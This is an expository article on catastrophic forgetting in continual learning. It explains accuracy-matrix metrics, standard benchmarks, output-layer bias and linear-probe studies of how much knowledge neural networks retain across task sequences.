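# Catastrophic forgetting and knowledge accumulation in continual learning: what standard benchmarks can and cannot show about long-term retention

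## How catastrophic forgetting is defined and measured

Continual learning means training one model on data whose distribution changes over time, usually as a sequence of tasks. The distribution stays fixed within each task. For example, a model might train on photographs of cats and dogs, and then on photographs of ships and lorries. An artificial neural network that learns one task and then trains on another usually loses most of its accuracy on the first, sometimes after very little new training. This rapid and drastic loss is called catastrophic forgetting. Because of it, according to the survey chapter *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), companies that want to add new data to a large network tend to retrain it from scratch on everything instead of training it on the new data alone.

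MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits (60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing), can be divided into five tasks of two digits each, starting with 0 and 1 and ending with 8 and 9. In plain fine-tuning, a network learns these tasks in order by ordinary gradient descent, without returning to earlier tasks or using any method to prevent forgetting. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, trained a network with two hidden layers this way, for 2,000 steps per task. When they then tested it on all ten digits, it got 19.9% right, about the same as a network that recognised every 8 and 9 and misread every other digit.

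The network had enough capacity to learn all the tasks, since the same architecture reached 97.9% accuracy when trained on the data from every task seen so far. This is called joint training, and most of the literature uses it as the upper reference. The forgetting comes from the order of the data. Each gradient step lowers the error on the current images, which are all 8s and 9s during the last task, and nothing in the training signal opposes weight changes that make the network worse at recognizing a 0.

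### The accuracy matrix

Most of the field's bookkeeping comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Suppose there are T tasks, each with its own test set. After the model finishes a task, the experimenter tests it on all T of them and writes the results down as one row of a table. The entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j straight after training on task i. The model gets no further training on task j before the test, so this is its zero-shot accuracy. (In work on language models the same phrase usually means answering a prompt that contains no worked examples, which is a different matter.)

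The matrix below is an invented example with three tasks of two classes each. At test time, the model is always told which task an image belongs to, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row: (0.60 + 0.75 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.75.

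Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from when the model finished learning each one to the end of the sequence, or the mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over all tasks except the last. Here the changes are 0.60 − 0.80 for task 1 and 0.75 − 0.95 for task 2, which average −0.20. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato treat a large negative value as catastrophic forgetting. A positive value would mean that learning later tasks had improved accuracy on earlier ones.

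Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting as the drop from the model's best earlier accuracy on a task to its current accuracy. Task 1 peaked at 0.90, after training on task 2, so its forgetting is 0.30. Task 2 peaked at 0.95, so its forgetting is 0.20. The average is 0.25, compared with a loss of 0.20 under backward transfer. They prefer the peak because backward transfer compares only two moments and so misses the improvement in between. Both versions are in use, so readers comparing forgetting scores across papers have to check which one applies.

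Neither number accounts for how much accuracy there was to lose. In the example, accuracy on both tasks fell 20 points from its level just after training. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), a paper on how network scale affects continual learning, therefore adds a relative measure, the drop as a share of accuracy just after training. By this measure, task 1 lost 25% and task 2 lost 21%. This still understates forgetting somewhat when random guessing scores 0.50, because it includes accuracy that guessing alone would give. Training raised accuracy on task 1 from 0.50 to 0.80, and the network later lost 20 of those 30 points. On task 2, it lost 20 of 45.

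Final average accuracy does not distinguish forgetting an old task from failing to learn a new one. Van de Ven and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme models. One scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, while the other scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second because it did not change after the first task. Both average 50%. Papers therefore also report learning accuracy, the mean of the diagonal (0.88 in the example). Chaudhry and colleagues add intransigence, which is the accuracy of a jointly trained reference model on the newest task minus the continual learner's accuracy on it. A method that freezes the weights will score very well on forgetting but poorly on intransigence.

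Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a single network on 20 tasks in sequence, each consisting of MNIST digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, the final average accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. Five passes per task lowered accuracy to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40. When the same network was trained on shuffled data instead, the extra passes raised accuracy from 0.83 to 0.89.

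The same matrix is still the standard tool for much larger models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, fine-tuned language models on 100 successive tasks, each a batch of question-and-answer pairs to memorise, and tested them on the same pairs. After the last task, plain fine-tuning averaged 1.2% accuracy over all 100 tasks, about what a model would score if it remembered only the final batch. The best single method against forgetting reached 8.1%, and the best combination of methods 34.9%. The models could no longer give most of the answers, though they may have retained knowledge that this test doesn't detect.

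### The standard benchmarks, and what the tester reveals

The five-task sequence of digit pairs is known as Split MNIST. Permuted MNIST uses the same images and keeps all ten digits in every task, but shuffles the pixels in a different fixed order for each task, so that the images look like unrelated noise from one task to the next. Van de Ven and Tolias use ten such tasks, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use 20. Split CIFAR-100 divides images of objects from 100 classes into tasks with no class in common. The number of tasks varies. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use 20 tasks of five classes, while *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) uses ten tasks. Practice has stayed close to these designs. For instance, *Information-Theoretic Dual Memory System for Continual Learning* (2025) tests its method on CIFAR-10 (a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100), split into five tasks of two classes,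 and on Permuted MNIST with 20 tasks.

How hard a benchmark is depends partly on what the model has to answer. In task-incremental testing, the model is told which task an input comes from, so it chooses only among that task's classes. In class-incremental testing, it must choose among all the classes seen so far. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network that first learns to tell pianos from guitars and later saxophones from violins. Unlike task-incremental testing, class-incremental testing requires the network to tell a piano from a violin, although it has never trained on the two together.

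Domain-incremental testing is an intermediate case in which the answer options are the same in every task and the tester does not tell the model which task an input belongs to. Permuted MNIST fits this case most naturally, since the model always has to identify the digit. In the Split MNIST version, the model has to say whether the digit is even or odd.

Van de Ven and Tolias ran both MNIST sequences under all three conditions. The figures are average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

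| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, plain fine-tuning | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| Split MNIST, joint training | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Permuted MNIST, plain fine-tuning | 81.8% | 78.5% | 17.3% |
| Permuted MNIST, joint training | 97.7% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The gap between 87.2% and 19.9% can't be attributed entirely to the harder question. The images, their order and the hidden layers were the same, but the output layers trained differently. In the task-incremental runs, each task had its own output units, and only the current task's units were active during training. In the class-incremental runs, the units of all the classes seen so far were active, so when the network trained on 8s and 9s, each step also pushed down the output for 0, which was never the right answer. The 87.2% is also easier to reach, because guessing between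 two digits already gives 50%.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which condition is fair. Chaudhry and colleagues favour the class-incremental one because, they argue, a deployed system will rarely be told which subset of labels to consider. They point out that if a task had just one class, revealing the task would reveal the answer. Van de Ven and colleagues note that with task labels one could keep a separate network for every task and forget nothing. They think the interesting question in that setting is whether shared learning can perform better than separate networks with the same resources.

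### What "catastrophic" meant

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that forgetting in neural networks might be fairly mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task could largely cancel out in their effect on old ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review that became the usual reference for the early work, describes their best-known experiment. A network first trained on the 17 "ones" addition facts, the single-digit sums that include a 1, until it had them all right. It then trained on the 17 "twos" facts. Within one to five training trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero.

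McCloskey and Cohen used the word "catastrophic" to contrast forgetting in their networks with forgetting in people. Psychologists already knew that new learning interferes with old. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had people learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as *dax* with *regal*) and then pair the same syllables with different adjectives. People forgot the first list, but fairly gradually. McCloskey and Cohen distinguished this "mere occurrence of interference" from the abrupt forgetting in their networks, which happened again when they imitated the human experiment more closely.

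Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar problem in networks that studied items one after another and were then tested on recognising them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. As they learned more, they also often became worse at telling studied items from unstudied ones. Ratcliff was evaluating the networks as theories of human memory, so these results counted against them.

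French traced catastrophic forgetting to neural networks' use of a single set of shared weights to store everything. Sharing weights helps the networks generalise to new inputs and cope with damaged ones, but it also means that a change made for one item disturbs the rest. Much of the early work on remedies therefore tried to make the internal patterns for different items overlap less. Interest revived after 2013, when researchers showed that the deep networks then becoming popular forgot in the same way.

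Researchers still use "catastrophic forgetting" to mean rapid, severe forgetting, but they have mostly dropped the comparison with people. There is no agreed threshold for how large a drop in accuracy must be to count as catastrophic. Accuracy on old tasks remains the usual measure, though not everyone accepts that a drop in accuracy is the right thing to measure. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting as inconsistency in a learner's predictions over time, a definition that does not depend on backward transfer. Its experiments suggest that a moderate amount of forgetting can make learning more efficient.

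### The conclusion in dispute

Early experiments scored a network by exact recognition, which meant presenting an old input and checking whether the output was close enough to the one the network originally learned. The accuracy matrix uses essentially the same test. A low score shows that the network no longer gives the right answer, but not whether it has lost what it learned or still holds some of it in a form that its output layer no longer uses. *Accessibility Collapse* calls these two possibilities destroyed representations and lost access, where a representation is the set of internal features that a network computes before its output layer.

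Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting and Knowledge Accumulation*, argue that researchers have gone beyond their evidence in concluding that new knowledge systematically replaces the old, because they drew this conclusion from zero-shot accuracy on short sequences of non-overlapping tasks. The paper challenges the conclusion with two concepts that the accuracy matrix does not capture.

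Knowledge retention is any measurable effect of learning a task that remains after training on other tasks, whether or not it appears in zero-shot accuracy. Detecting it requires comparing a network that learned task 1 and then several others with a matched network that never saw task 1. Both may score no better than chance on task 1, but the first has retained knowledge if it relearns the task faster, or if a new linear classifier trained on its frozen features (a linear probe) classifies the task 1 images more accurately. Lesort and colleagues used a version of the relearning test, measuring accuracy on an old task after one extra pass through its data. That accuracy declined slowly while the network trained on unrelated tasks, even though zero-shot accuracy had collapsed.

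Knowledge accumulation is an increase in a model's total knowledge over a long sequence of tasks, which occurs when learning outweighs forgetting. It can appear in zero-shot accuracy, but it is a trend, so one low score after five tasks is little evidence for or against it. Plain fine-tuning also has almost no chance to show this trend on the standard sequences, because each class appears in only one task. A model that forgets much of each task but could build on what it retains never gets a second exposure to the same classes.

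Zero-shot accuracy still matters. Lesort and colleagues concede that in many practical settings it is what people want, and a model that needs retraining before it can answer is of limited use to someone who needs the answer now. They object to treating a loss of performance as proof that knowledge was erased. Concluding that the knowledge survives requires just as much care. Researchers in the 1990s also measured memory by relearning speed, and found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often recover it very quickly. But according to French, later work showed that some catastrophic forgetting was deeper than this.

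## What the standard test fixes in advance

The usual experiment, whose design Lesort and colleagues object to, combines several separate choices. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, give a notation that helps to separate them. They describe a data stream by a set of distributions, one per task, and the probability that each training example comes from each distribution. These probabilities can change in any way over time, so a stream can drift slowly from one task to the next, mix several tasks, or bring an old one back. In what the paper calls the "academic" setting, which most experiments use, one probability is 1 at any time and the others are 0, and a task never returns once its probability has fallen back to 0.

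Each class appears in only one task. Training presents the tasks in separate blocks with abrupt changes between them, so no gradient step teaches the model to distinguish classes from different tasks, even though class-incremental testing requires a single output layer to do so.

Task sequences are also short. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) re-ran 19 published methods in the settings of their original papers. Those settings ranged from 2 to 50 tasks, and all but two had between 5 and 20. The same degree of forgetting gives different scores depending on the number of tasks. A network that gets the last task right and everything else wrong scores 20% on five equal tasks and 10% on ten. On Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, van de Ven and colleagues measured 7.7% for plain fine-tuning, which is what a network would score if it correctly classified about three-quarters of the images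 from the last ten classes and no others.

Finally, the accuracy matrix gets a new row only when a task ends, so it contains no measurements from the middle of a task.

### How the output layer loses old classes

The last layer of a classifier turns the features φ(x) of an input x into one score per class, called a logit:

z_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

The weights w_k determine how well the features match class k. The layer adds the same bias b_k for every input. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class.

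In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive how training changes the biases. The gradient of the loss with respect to b_k is p_k − 1 if k is the correct class and p_k otherwise. With a learning rate η, each gradient descent step therefore raises the bias of the correct class y by η(1 − p_y) and lowers the bias of every other class k by ηp_k.

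When the network that has learned 0 and 1 moves on to 2 and 3, 0 is never the correct answer, so the gradient on its bias equals p_0, the probability that the network still gives to 0. This is always positive, so under plain gradient descent the bias falls at every step, fastest at the start, while the network still mistakes some of the new digits for old ones, and more slowly as p_0 approaches zero. Other optimisers, and devices such as weight decay, can change the exact path. The weights w_0 change too, by −ηp_0φ(x), which moves them away from the features of the current images. How much this hurts the recognition of a real 0 depends on how far its features overlap with those of 2s and 3s.

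Gradients are largest when the network is confidently wrong. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, trained one network on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, and another on ordinary MNIST and then on a pixel-shuffled copy (Permuted MNIST). Early in the second task, the average entropy of the predictions was 0.003 for the split digits and 0.453 for the shuffled images, where 0 means complete certainty. The new digits look like the old ones, so the network confidently gives them old labels, which produced much larger gradients in the output layer. The shuffled images resemble nothing the network has seen, so its predictions are less certain. This is probably one reason why Permuted MNIST produces milder forgetting. Another is that no class is ever absent when the permuted tasks share their outputs. Farquhar and Gal add that, early in training, gradients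 in the output layer are several orders of magnitude larger than those in the early layers, so the output layer changes first and most.

Other researchers had found the resulting skew in trained networks. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) corrected it after training. It left the old-class logits alone, replaced each new-class logit o with αo + β, and fitted α and β on a small validation set with every other layer frozen. This was enough to correct the bias in the output layer. Two numbers can't restore missing features, so they must have repaired only the scale of the logits. The method needs examples of the old classes, both for the validation set and for replay during training, so the result is weak evidence about networks that never see old data again. Replay alone does not remove the skew. *Bypassing Logits Bias in Online Class-Incremental Learning with a Generative Framework*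 (2022) averaged the logits on test images after each task and found them much higher for the classes just learned than for older ones.

Gradient masking also prevents the push by blocking updates to the output units of classes absent from the current data. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes one form of it, the "labels trick", which computes the softmax only over the classes in the current mini-batch. Absent classes therefore do not enter the loss and receive no gradient.

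Masking output units protects old classes only partly. *Continual Learning by Three-Phase Consolidation* (2024) points out that the weights in the layers below still change in response to the current classes, so a masked class's features can shift while its output unit stays fixed. Masking also removes the signal that would teach the network not to call an 8 a 0. The paper's method therefore masks all old classes only in its first phase. It later allows corrections when there is a risk of misclassification, and it drops the masks once the classes are balanced. *Continual Learning in Deep Networks* (2021), which studied the output layer separately from the features, distinguished three sources of falling performance in that layer: forgetting, interference, and "projection drift", in which the features that reach the layer change. Masking the output units cannot prevent this drift.

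### Two networks with the same score

Two networks can finish Split MNIST with the same accuracy even if one has kept much more of what it learned. In one, the features still separate all ten digits perfectly, but the output biases for 0 to 7 are so low that the network always answers 8 or 9. In the other, training has erased every feature except those that distinguish 8 from 9. Both get the last task right and the other four wrong, so both score 20%. If both learned each task perfectly at first, their accuracy matrices can be identical, which would make their backward transfer and forgetting scores identical too. Plain fine-tuning's 19.9% on this benchmark is consistent with either network, or with anything in between.

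The first network is plausible. Zheng and colleagues took a ResNet18 (a common image classifier) trained on all of CIFAR-10 and changed only the bias of one class, subtracting 15 from it. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.2% to zero. Accuracy on the other nine rose slightly, from 95.5% to 96.1%, because the network no longer mistook their images for the missing class. The study was about machine unlearning, the deliberate removal of something from a trained model. Features that stay intact despite a zero score are a privacy problem in unlearning but would be good news in continual learning.

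They also continued to train a full CIFAR-10 network on data without three of the classes, much as plain fine-tuning does, and the biases of the missing classes dropped far below the rest. The same happened in a network trained from scratch without those classes. A skewed output layer is therefore a sign that a class was absent from recent training, but it is not evidence that the features for that class survive.

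### Naming the task

An easy way to tell the two imagined networks apart is to name the task at test time, so that the model chooses only between that task's two classes, such as 0 and 1. The intact network then recovers most of its accuracy, provided the biases for those two classes fell by similar amounts. The erased network scores at chance (50%) on each of the first four tasks.

Van de Ven and colleagues compared the two ways of testing on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-100, which was divided into ten tasks of ten classes. They ran plain fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The figures are average accuracy at the end of the sequence.

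| | Task named | Choice among all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, plain fine-tuning | 84.3% | 19.9% |
| Split MNIST, EWC | 99.1% | 20.6% |
| Split MNIST, joint training | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| Split CIFAR-100, plain fine-tuning | 61.4% | 7.7% |
| Split CIFAR-100, EWC | 76.3% | 8.2% |
| Split CIFAR-100, joint training | 78.8% | 49.8% |

The CIFAR-100 row for plain fine-tuning is more striking, since guessing among ten classes gives only 10%. With the task named, the fine-tuned network kept about three-quarters of joint training's margin over guessing. However, two features of the set-up inflate this result. The convolutional layers, which extract visual features, had already been trained on CIFAR-10, and the researchers froze them, so the network could not forget most of its visual features. The output layer also trained differently in the two conditions, as it did in the earlier MNIST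 runs.

EWC looks nearly perfect in the left-hand column and useless in the right-hand one. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that such methods preserve what the network learned within each task but can't supply comparisons between tasks, which the network never made. Some of what is counted as forgetting in the right-hand column is therefore knowledge the network never had.

Farquhar and Gal ran a cleaner comparison by keeping training the same and changing only the test. They trained on Split MNIST with one shared output layer. In one version of the test, they zeroed the outputs of every class outside the correct task before picking the most probable class. Without this mask, EWC and a related method, variational continual learning, got only the most recent task right, while a method that also trained on generated images of old digits averaged 96%. With the mask, all the methods succeeded,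 and the same was true on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images. Farquhar and Gal concluded that revealing the task at test time makes failing methods look good. Their result also shows that networks which seem to have forgotten everything can still tell the old classes apart. These networks had some protection against forgetting, though, so the result may not carry over to plain fine-tuning.

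*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) reports forgetting for plain fine-tuning, in percentage points, under both conditions. On Split MNIST, forgetting was 99.1 points when the network had to choose among all classes and 5.2 when it knew the task. On CIFAR-10, split into pairs of classes, the figures were 96.4 and 46.2. The second CIFAR-10 figure is lower mainly because guessing between two classes still gives 50% accuracy. A network can't lose 96.4 points unless it first reached at least 96.4% accuracy. If it learned the pairs about equally well in both conditions, it had only about 46 points to lose when it knew the task, and it lost practically all of them. The output-layer skew explains most of the forgetting on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, knowing the task helped very little, so the features, or the match between the features and the output weights, must also have changed badly.

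### What two audits found

*Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya et al., October 2026) reviews 14 benchmarks and records which properties of the data stream each one specifies. Split MNIST, Split CIFAR-100 and Permuted MNIST all present tasks in blocks, switch abruptly and tell the learner where the boundaries lie. Researchers run Split CIFAR-100 with 2 to 50 classes per task and commonly assign classes to tasks at random for each run, so two papers that use it may have used different task sequences. The benchmark also doesn't specify how similar the classes within a task are. No benchmark in the review varies how abruptly the data change while keeping their grouping into blocks fixed, or the reverse, so these benchmarks can't show which of the two causes forgetting.

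Korte and colleagues also argue that forgetting depends on where the experimenter draws the boundaries between tasks, because the rows and columns of the accuracy matrix are the tasks. Suppose a network trains on four blocks of data, and after each block it gets that block entirely right and the others entirely wrong. Scored as four tasks, it has a final average accuracy of 0.25 and a backward transfer of −1. If every two blocks count as one task, the network gets half of the first task right when that task ends and none of it right at the end of the sequence, so backward transfer is −0.5. Final average accuracy is still 0.25. The weights, the data and their order are the same, but measured forgetting is halved because what the network lost within a task now counts as never having been learned. Korte and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Filat and colleagues that found this kind of shift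 with the stream, the model and the training budget held fixed.

They ran small experiments in which a student network learned to imitate a teacher network whose weights moved gradually along a fixed path. They divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks and kept the total at 10,000 training examples. With more tasks, the student did worse on parts of the path that differed from its end and better on parts that resembled the end, even much earlier ones. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed the pattern of errors, and shuffling the tasks removed any link between how early a task came and how well the student retained it. However, each task used a single snapshot of the teacher, so changing the number of tasks also changed the training data. They used toy networks and left tests on standard benchmarks to future work.

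LibContinual, from December 2025, measured the effects of changing the usual protocol. Li and colleagues identify three assumptions behind most evaluations: that the learner can go through each task's data many times, that different methods' memory use need not be counted in the same way, and that the classes within a task are related.

Li and colleagues first allowed only a single pass through the data, in batches of ten images. Methods that train a network from scratch collapsed. EWC scored exactly 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance. iCaRL, which stores some old images and classifies new ones by comparing them with the average features of each class, averaged 19.7% across the CIFAR-100 tasks, against about 64% in the library's reproduction of its original ten-task setting. Methods built on a large pre-trained model mostly ended between 70% and 88% on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues attribute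 the collapse mainly to the networks getting too little training to fit the data in the first place. These low scores therefore shouldn't be taken as a measure of forgetting.

One study compared memory costs by converting everything a method stores, whether images, features or extra parameters, into megabytes. iCaRL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 35% with 4 MB to over 90% with 100 MB. Among methods that train from scratch, much of the ranking in published tables may reflect how much old data each method keeps. Extra memory helped methods with pre-trained models much less. RanPAC, for example, gained about one percentage point on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, when its storage grew from 16 MB to 439 MB.

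The last change was to the make-up of tasks. In a common benchmark, each of five image datasets forms one task, so digits appear in one task and clothes in another. Li and colleagues pooled all the classes and assigned them to tasks at random, so a 7 might share a task with dogs and aeroplanes. RanPAC fell from 87.1% to 58.0%. MoE-Adapter4CL, which routes inputs to different small "expert" modules, rose from 52.9% to 76.8%. iCaRL barely moved (81.2% and 81.8%), and EWC went from 26.2% to 28.7%, well within the variation between runs. A method's rank on the original benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its rank on the shuffled one. All the audit's variations keep the most consequential choice, which is that each class belongs to one task and never returns.

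### The case for the standard test

Never bringing a class back is a sensible choice because later practice then can't inflate its score. Suppose the 0s came back in the fourth task. A good final score on 0 could come from the first task, from fresh learning in the fourth, or from both, and the experimenter would need a control network trained on 0s only in the fourth task to tell these apart. Korte and colleagues criticize the synthetic benchmarks but credit them with much of what is reliably known about forgetting, because they take few resources to run, are reproducible, and hold many factors fixed.

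Farquhar and Gal justify the hard version of the test with examples of where it would apply. They imagine a Mars rover that crosses new kinds of terrain and must still be able to drive on the old kind. It can't practise on the old terrain without going back there, and when it does go back, it has to steer at once. They also describe a diagnostic system that one hospital develops on its own patients and a second hospital refines on different patients, when the first hospital's data is not allowed to leave the building. Farquhar and Gal also rule out telling the model which task it faces, since a rover that could reliably tell rock from dust might not need continual learning at all. Of the existing designs, they recommend Split MNIST with one shared output layer as the simplest that meets their requirements. They also tried going through all the data five times, and the methods that had failed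 before still failed.

This is a strong argument for measuring what a model can do now, without help. It doesn't show what the model has lost, because a rover would get stuck whether its output layer was skewed or its features were erased. It also doesn't justify the standard stream's assumption that old conditions never return. Farquhar and Gal object to deliberately retraining on data that the system was supposed to give up, but similar data can arrive again without anyone having stored the old data. One of their own examples is a safety system for wind turbines, which has to predict the wind an hour ahead as wind patterns change with the seasons. Each winter brings new data much like the previous winter's.

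## What the internal features keep, and compared with what

Telling a network which task an image belongs to avoids part of the skew in its output layer, but the old output weights are still applied to features that later training has changed. To find out what the features contain, researchers discard the old output layer and train a new one.

### The linear probe

To test what a network's features still hold about task 1 after it has learned ten tasks in order, researchers can freeze every weight below the output layer, pass the task 1 training images through the network and record the feature vector φ(x) for each image. They then train a new linear classifier from scratch to predict the labels from those vectors, and measure its accuracy on the task 1 test images. The classifier can only compute weighted sums of the features, so a high score means that the features already contained the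 information in a fairly accessible form. Researchers were already using linear probes like this one to evaluate networks that learn without labels when Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) applied them to forgetting in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*.

Let P(i, j) be the probe's accuracy on task j, using the features of the network as it stood after task i. The representation forgetting of task j by the end of task i is then:

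P(j, j) − P(i, j)

The subtraction is the same as for the accuracy matrix, but each entry here is measured with a newly trained output layer. That layer learns from the old task's full training set, which the continual learner no longer has. A high probe score therefore means that someone who had kept the data could make the network do the task by refitting one layer, not that the network can still do it.

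Davari and colleagues show how a network can lose accuracy on a task without losing information about it. They imagine a network with one shared set of features and a separate output layer, or head, for each task, and suppose that later training only reorders the features. If feature 1 responded to wings and feature 2 to wheels, the head for an early task might have scored "bird" as feature 1 minus feature 2. After the two features swap places, the same head gives lorries a high score for "bird" and birds a low one. The accuracy matrix would show a collapse, yet every feature is still there. A new head needs only the old weights in the new order, so the best possible probe scores exactly what it scored before.

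The same holds for any change that a matrix can reverse. If later training turns each feature vector φ into Aφ, where A is invertible, then replacing a head's weights w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives every image its old score. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, build a measure of drift on this idea. They look for the linear map T that best carries the new features back onto the old ones, and record the worst error that remains over the old task's inputs:

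D = min_T max_x ‖h_old(x) − T h_new(x)‖

Here h(x) is the output of one layer for the input x. If D is zero, any linear classifier C that worked on the old features has an equivalent, CT, on the new ones, so the new features have lost nothing a probe could use. In their experiments, representation forgetting increased almost linearly with D.

Real training does more than rearrange features. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) fitted a linear map of this kind to networks that had learned two tasks in a row. The map restored most of the lost accuracy on the first task, but it restored all of it only under learning without forgetting (LwF), which trains a network to keep reproducing the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. The gap that remained with the other methods suggests that some of the information was lost. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a different kind of change in toy models,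 where the new task sometimes reused the old features and amplified them, so the old readout, fitted to smaller values, misread them. When the two tasks conflicted, training rearranged the shared features relative to one another.

### Milder forgetting under the probe

Davari and colleagues trained networks on several task sequences and compared the accuracy of each network's own heads, which they call observed accuracy, with the accuracy of a probe. They always told the network which task an image came from.

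In one sequence, a ResNet-18 learned ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and then three small datasets: 5,360 photographs of indoor scenes, 6,033 of birds and 2,040 of flowers. The network was tested on ImageNet again after each one. Under plain fine-tuning, observed accuracy on ImageNet fell heavily, but probe accuracy fell much less and stayed close to that of networks trained with LwF or EWC. EWC with a very strong penalty on weight changes kept the most ImageNet accuracy on both measures, but it reached only 38.3% on the birds, against 54.5% for plain fine-tuning. This was a fairly gentle test of forgetting, since ImageNet teaches broad features and the later datasets are tiny beside it.

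Split CIFAR-100, with ten tasks of ten classes, is closer to standard practice. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on task 1. Replay here means storing a few images of each old class and mixing them into later training.

| | Own head, after task 1 | Own head, after task 10 | Probe, after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| LwF | 82.1% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 82.7% | 52.1% | 74.2% |
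| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

The larger replay buffer beats plain fine-tuning by 40 points when measured with the network's own head, but by 11 when measured with the probe. Making the fine-tuned network four times as wide left its observed accuracy on task 1 almost unchanged (21.2%) but raised its probe accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5%, so looking only at the output would hide the effect of width.

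The longest sequence had 200 tasks of five classes each, drawn from ImageNet with its images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Davari and colleagues tracked probe accuracy on task 1 throughout. Plain fine-tuning caught up with LwF in the later stages. They also fine-tuned a network with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of other images away. By the end, this network had higher probe accuracy on task 1 than a network with a replay buffer of five images per class, even though it never saw the task 1 images again.

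Features in this condition can be reused with a few images per class and no further training. After training a network on Split CIFAR-100 with the contrastive loss, Davari and colleagues picked five random images per class and averaged each class's features. Classifying each test image by the nearest average gave 53.9% accuracy over all ten tasks. Replay with the same number of images reached 54.8%, but it needed to train on them throughout the sequence.

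They conclude that in many commonly studied cases the features of a fine-tuned network "undergo minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information". They add that they did not study class-incremental testing, that accuracy may not capture everything a network retains, and that more distant tasks might give different results.

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* reports a starker contrast on Split CIFAR-100. After learning all ten tasks, a ResNet-18 scored 0.000 on the first, while a probe scored 0.468, down from 0.616 just after the network learned that task. But the study didn't probe an untrained network, so it can't show how much of the 0.468 came from learning the first task. It also re-scored saved copies of the network and found their accuracy unchanged, but this isn't evidence of retention because a saved copy's weights don't change.

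### Where the probe starts

In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) object mainly that this line of work lacks a comparison with an untrained network. A network's own head can only guess on a task the network has never trained on. A probe learns from that task's labels, so it can score well above chance even on features that were not shaped by training on the task.

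Hess and colleagues split MiniImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on 19 of the tasks in order and held out the last. Their figures imply that a probe reached about 45% on the held-out task when the network's weights were still random, against 20% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 64.4% after the network had learned one other task and to 70.4% after all 19.

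This changes what a drop in probe accuracy means. A network's own head can lose nearly everything it gained and fall back to 20%, but the probe has a much higher floor, so it has fewer points to lose. Hess and colleagues therefore divide the loss by what the training on that task had added. They call the result relative forgetting:

relative forgetting = (r(j, j) − r(j+n, j)) / (r(j, j) − r(j−1, j))

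Here r(i, j) is accuracy on task j after training on task i, measured with either the network's own head or a probe, and n is the number of tasks learned since task j. Unlike the relative measure in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, this one excludes the accuracy the network already had on a task before training on it.

In an invented example, a probe of a network's internal features scores 60% on a task before the network trains on it, 75% just after, and 65% at the end of the sequence. The probe loses 10 of the 15 points that training added, or 67% of the gain. Over the same period, the network's own head might go from 20% to 75% and back to 25%, losing 50 of the 55 points it gained, or 91%. The head loses five times as many points as the probe, but the difference is much smaller when the loss is measured as a share of the gain, called relative forgetting. Relative forgetting above 100% would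 mean that the network ended up worse on the task than before it trained on it.

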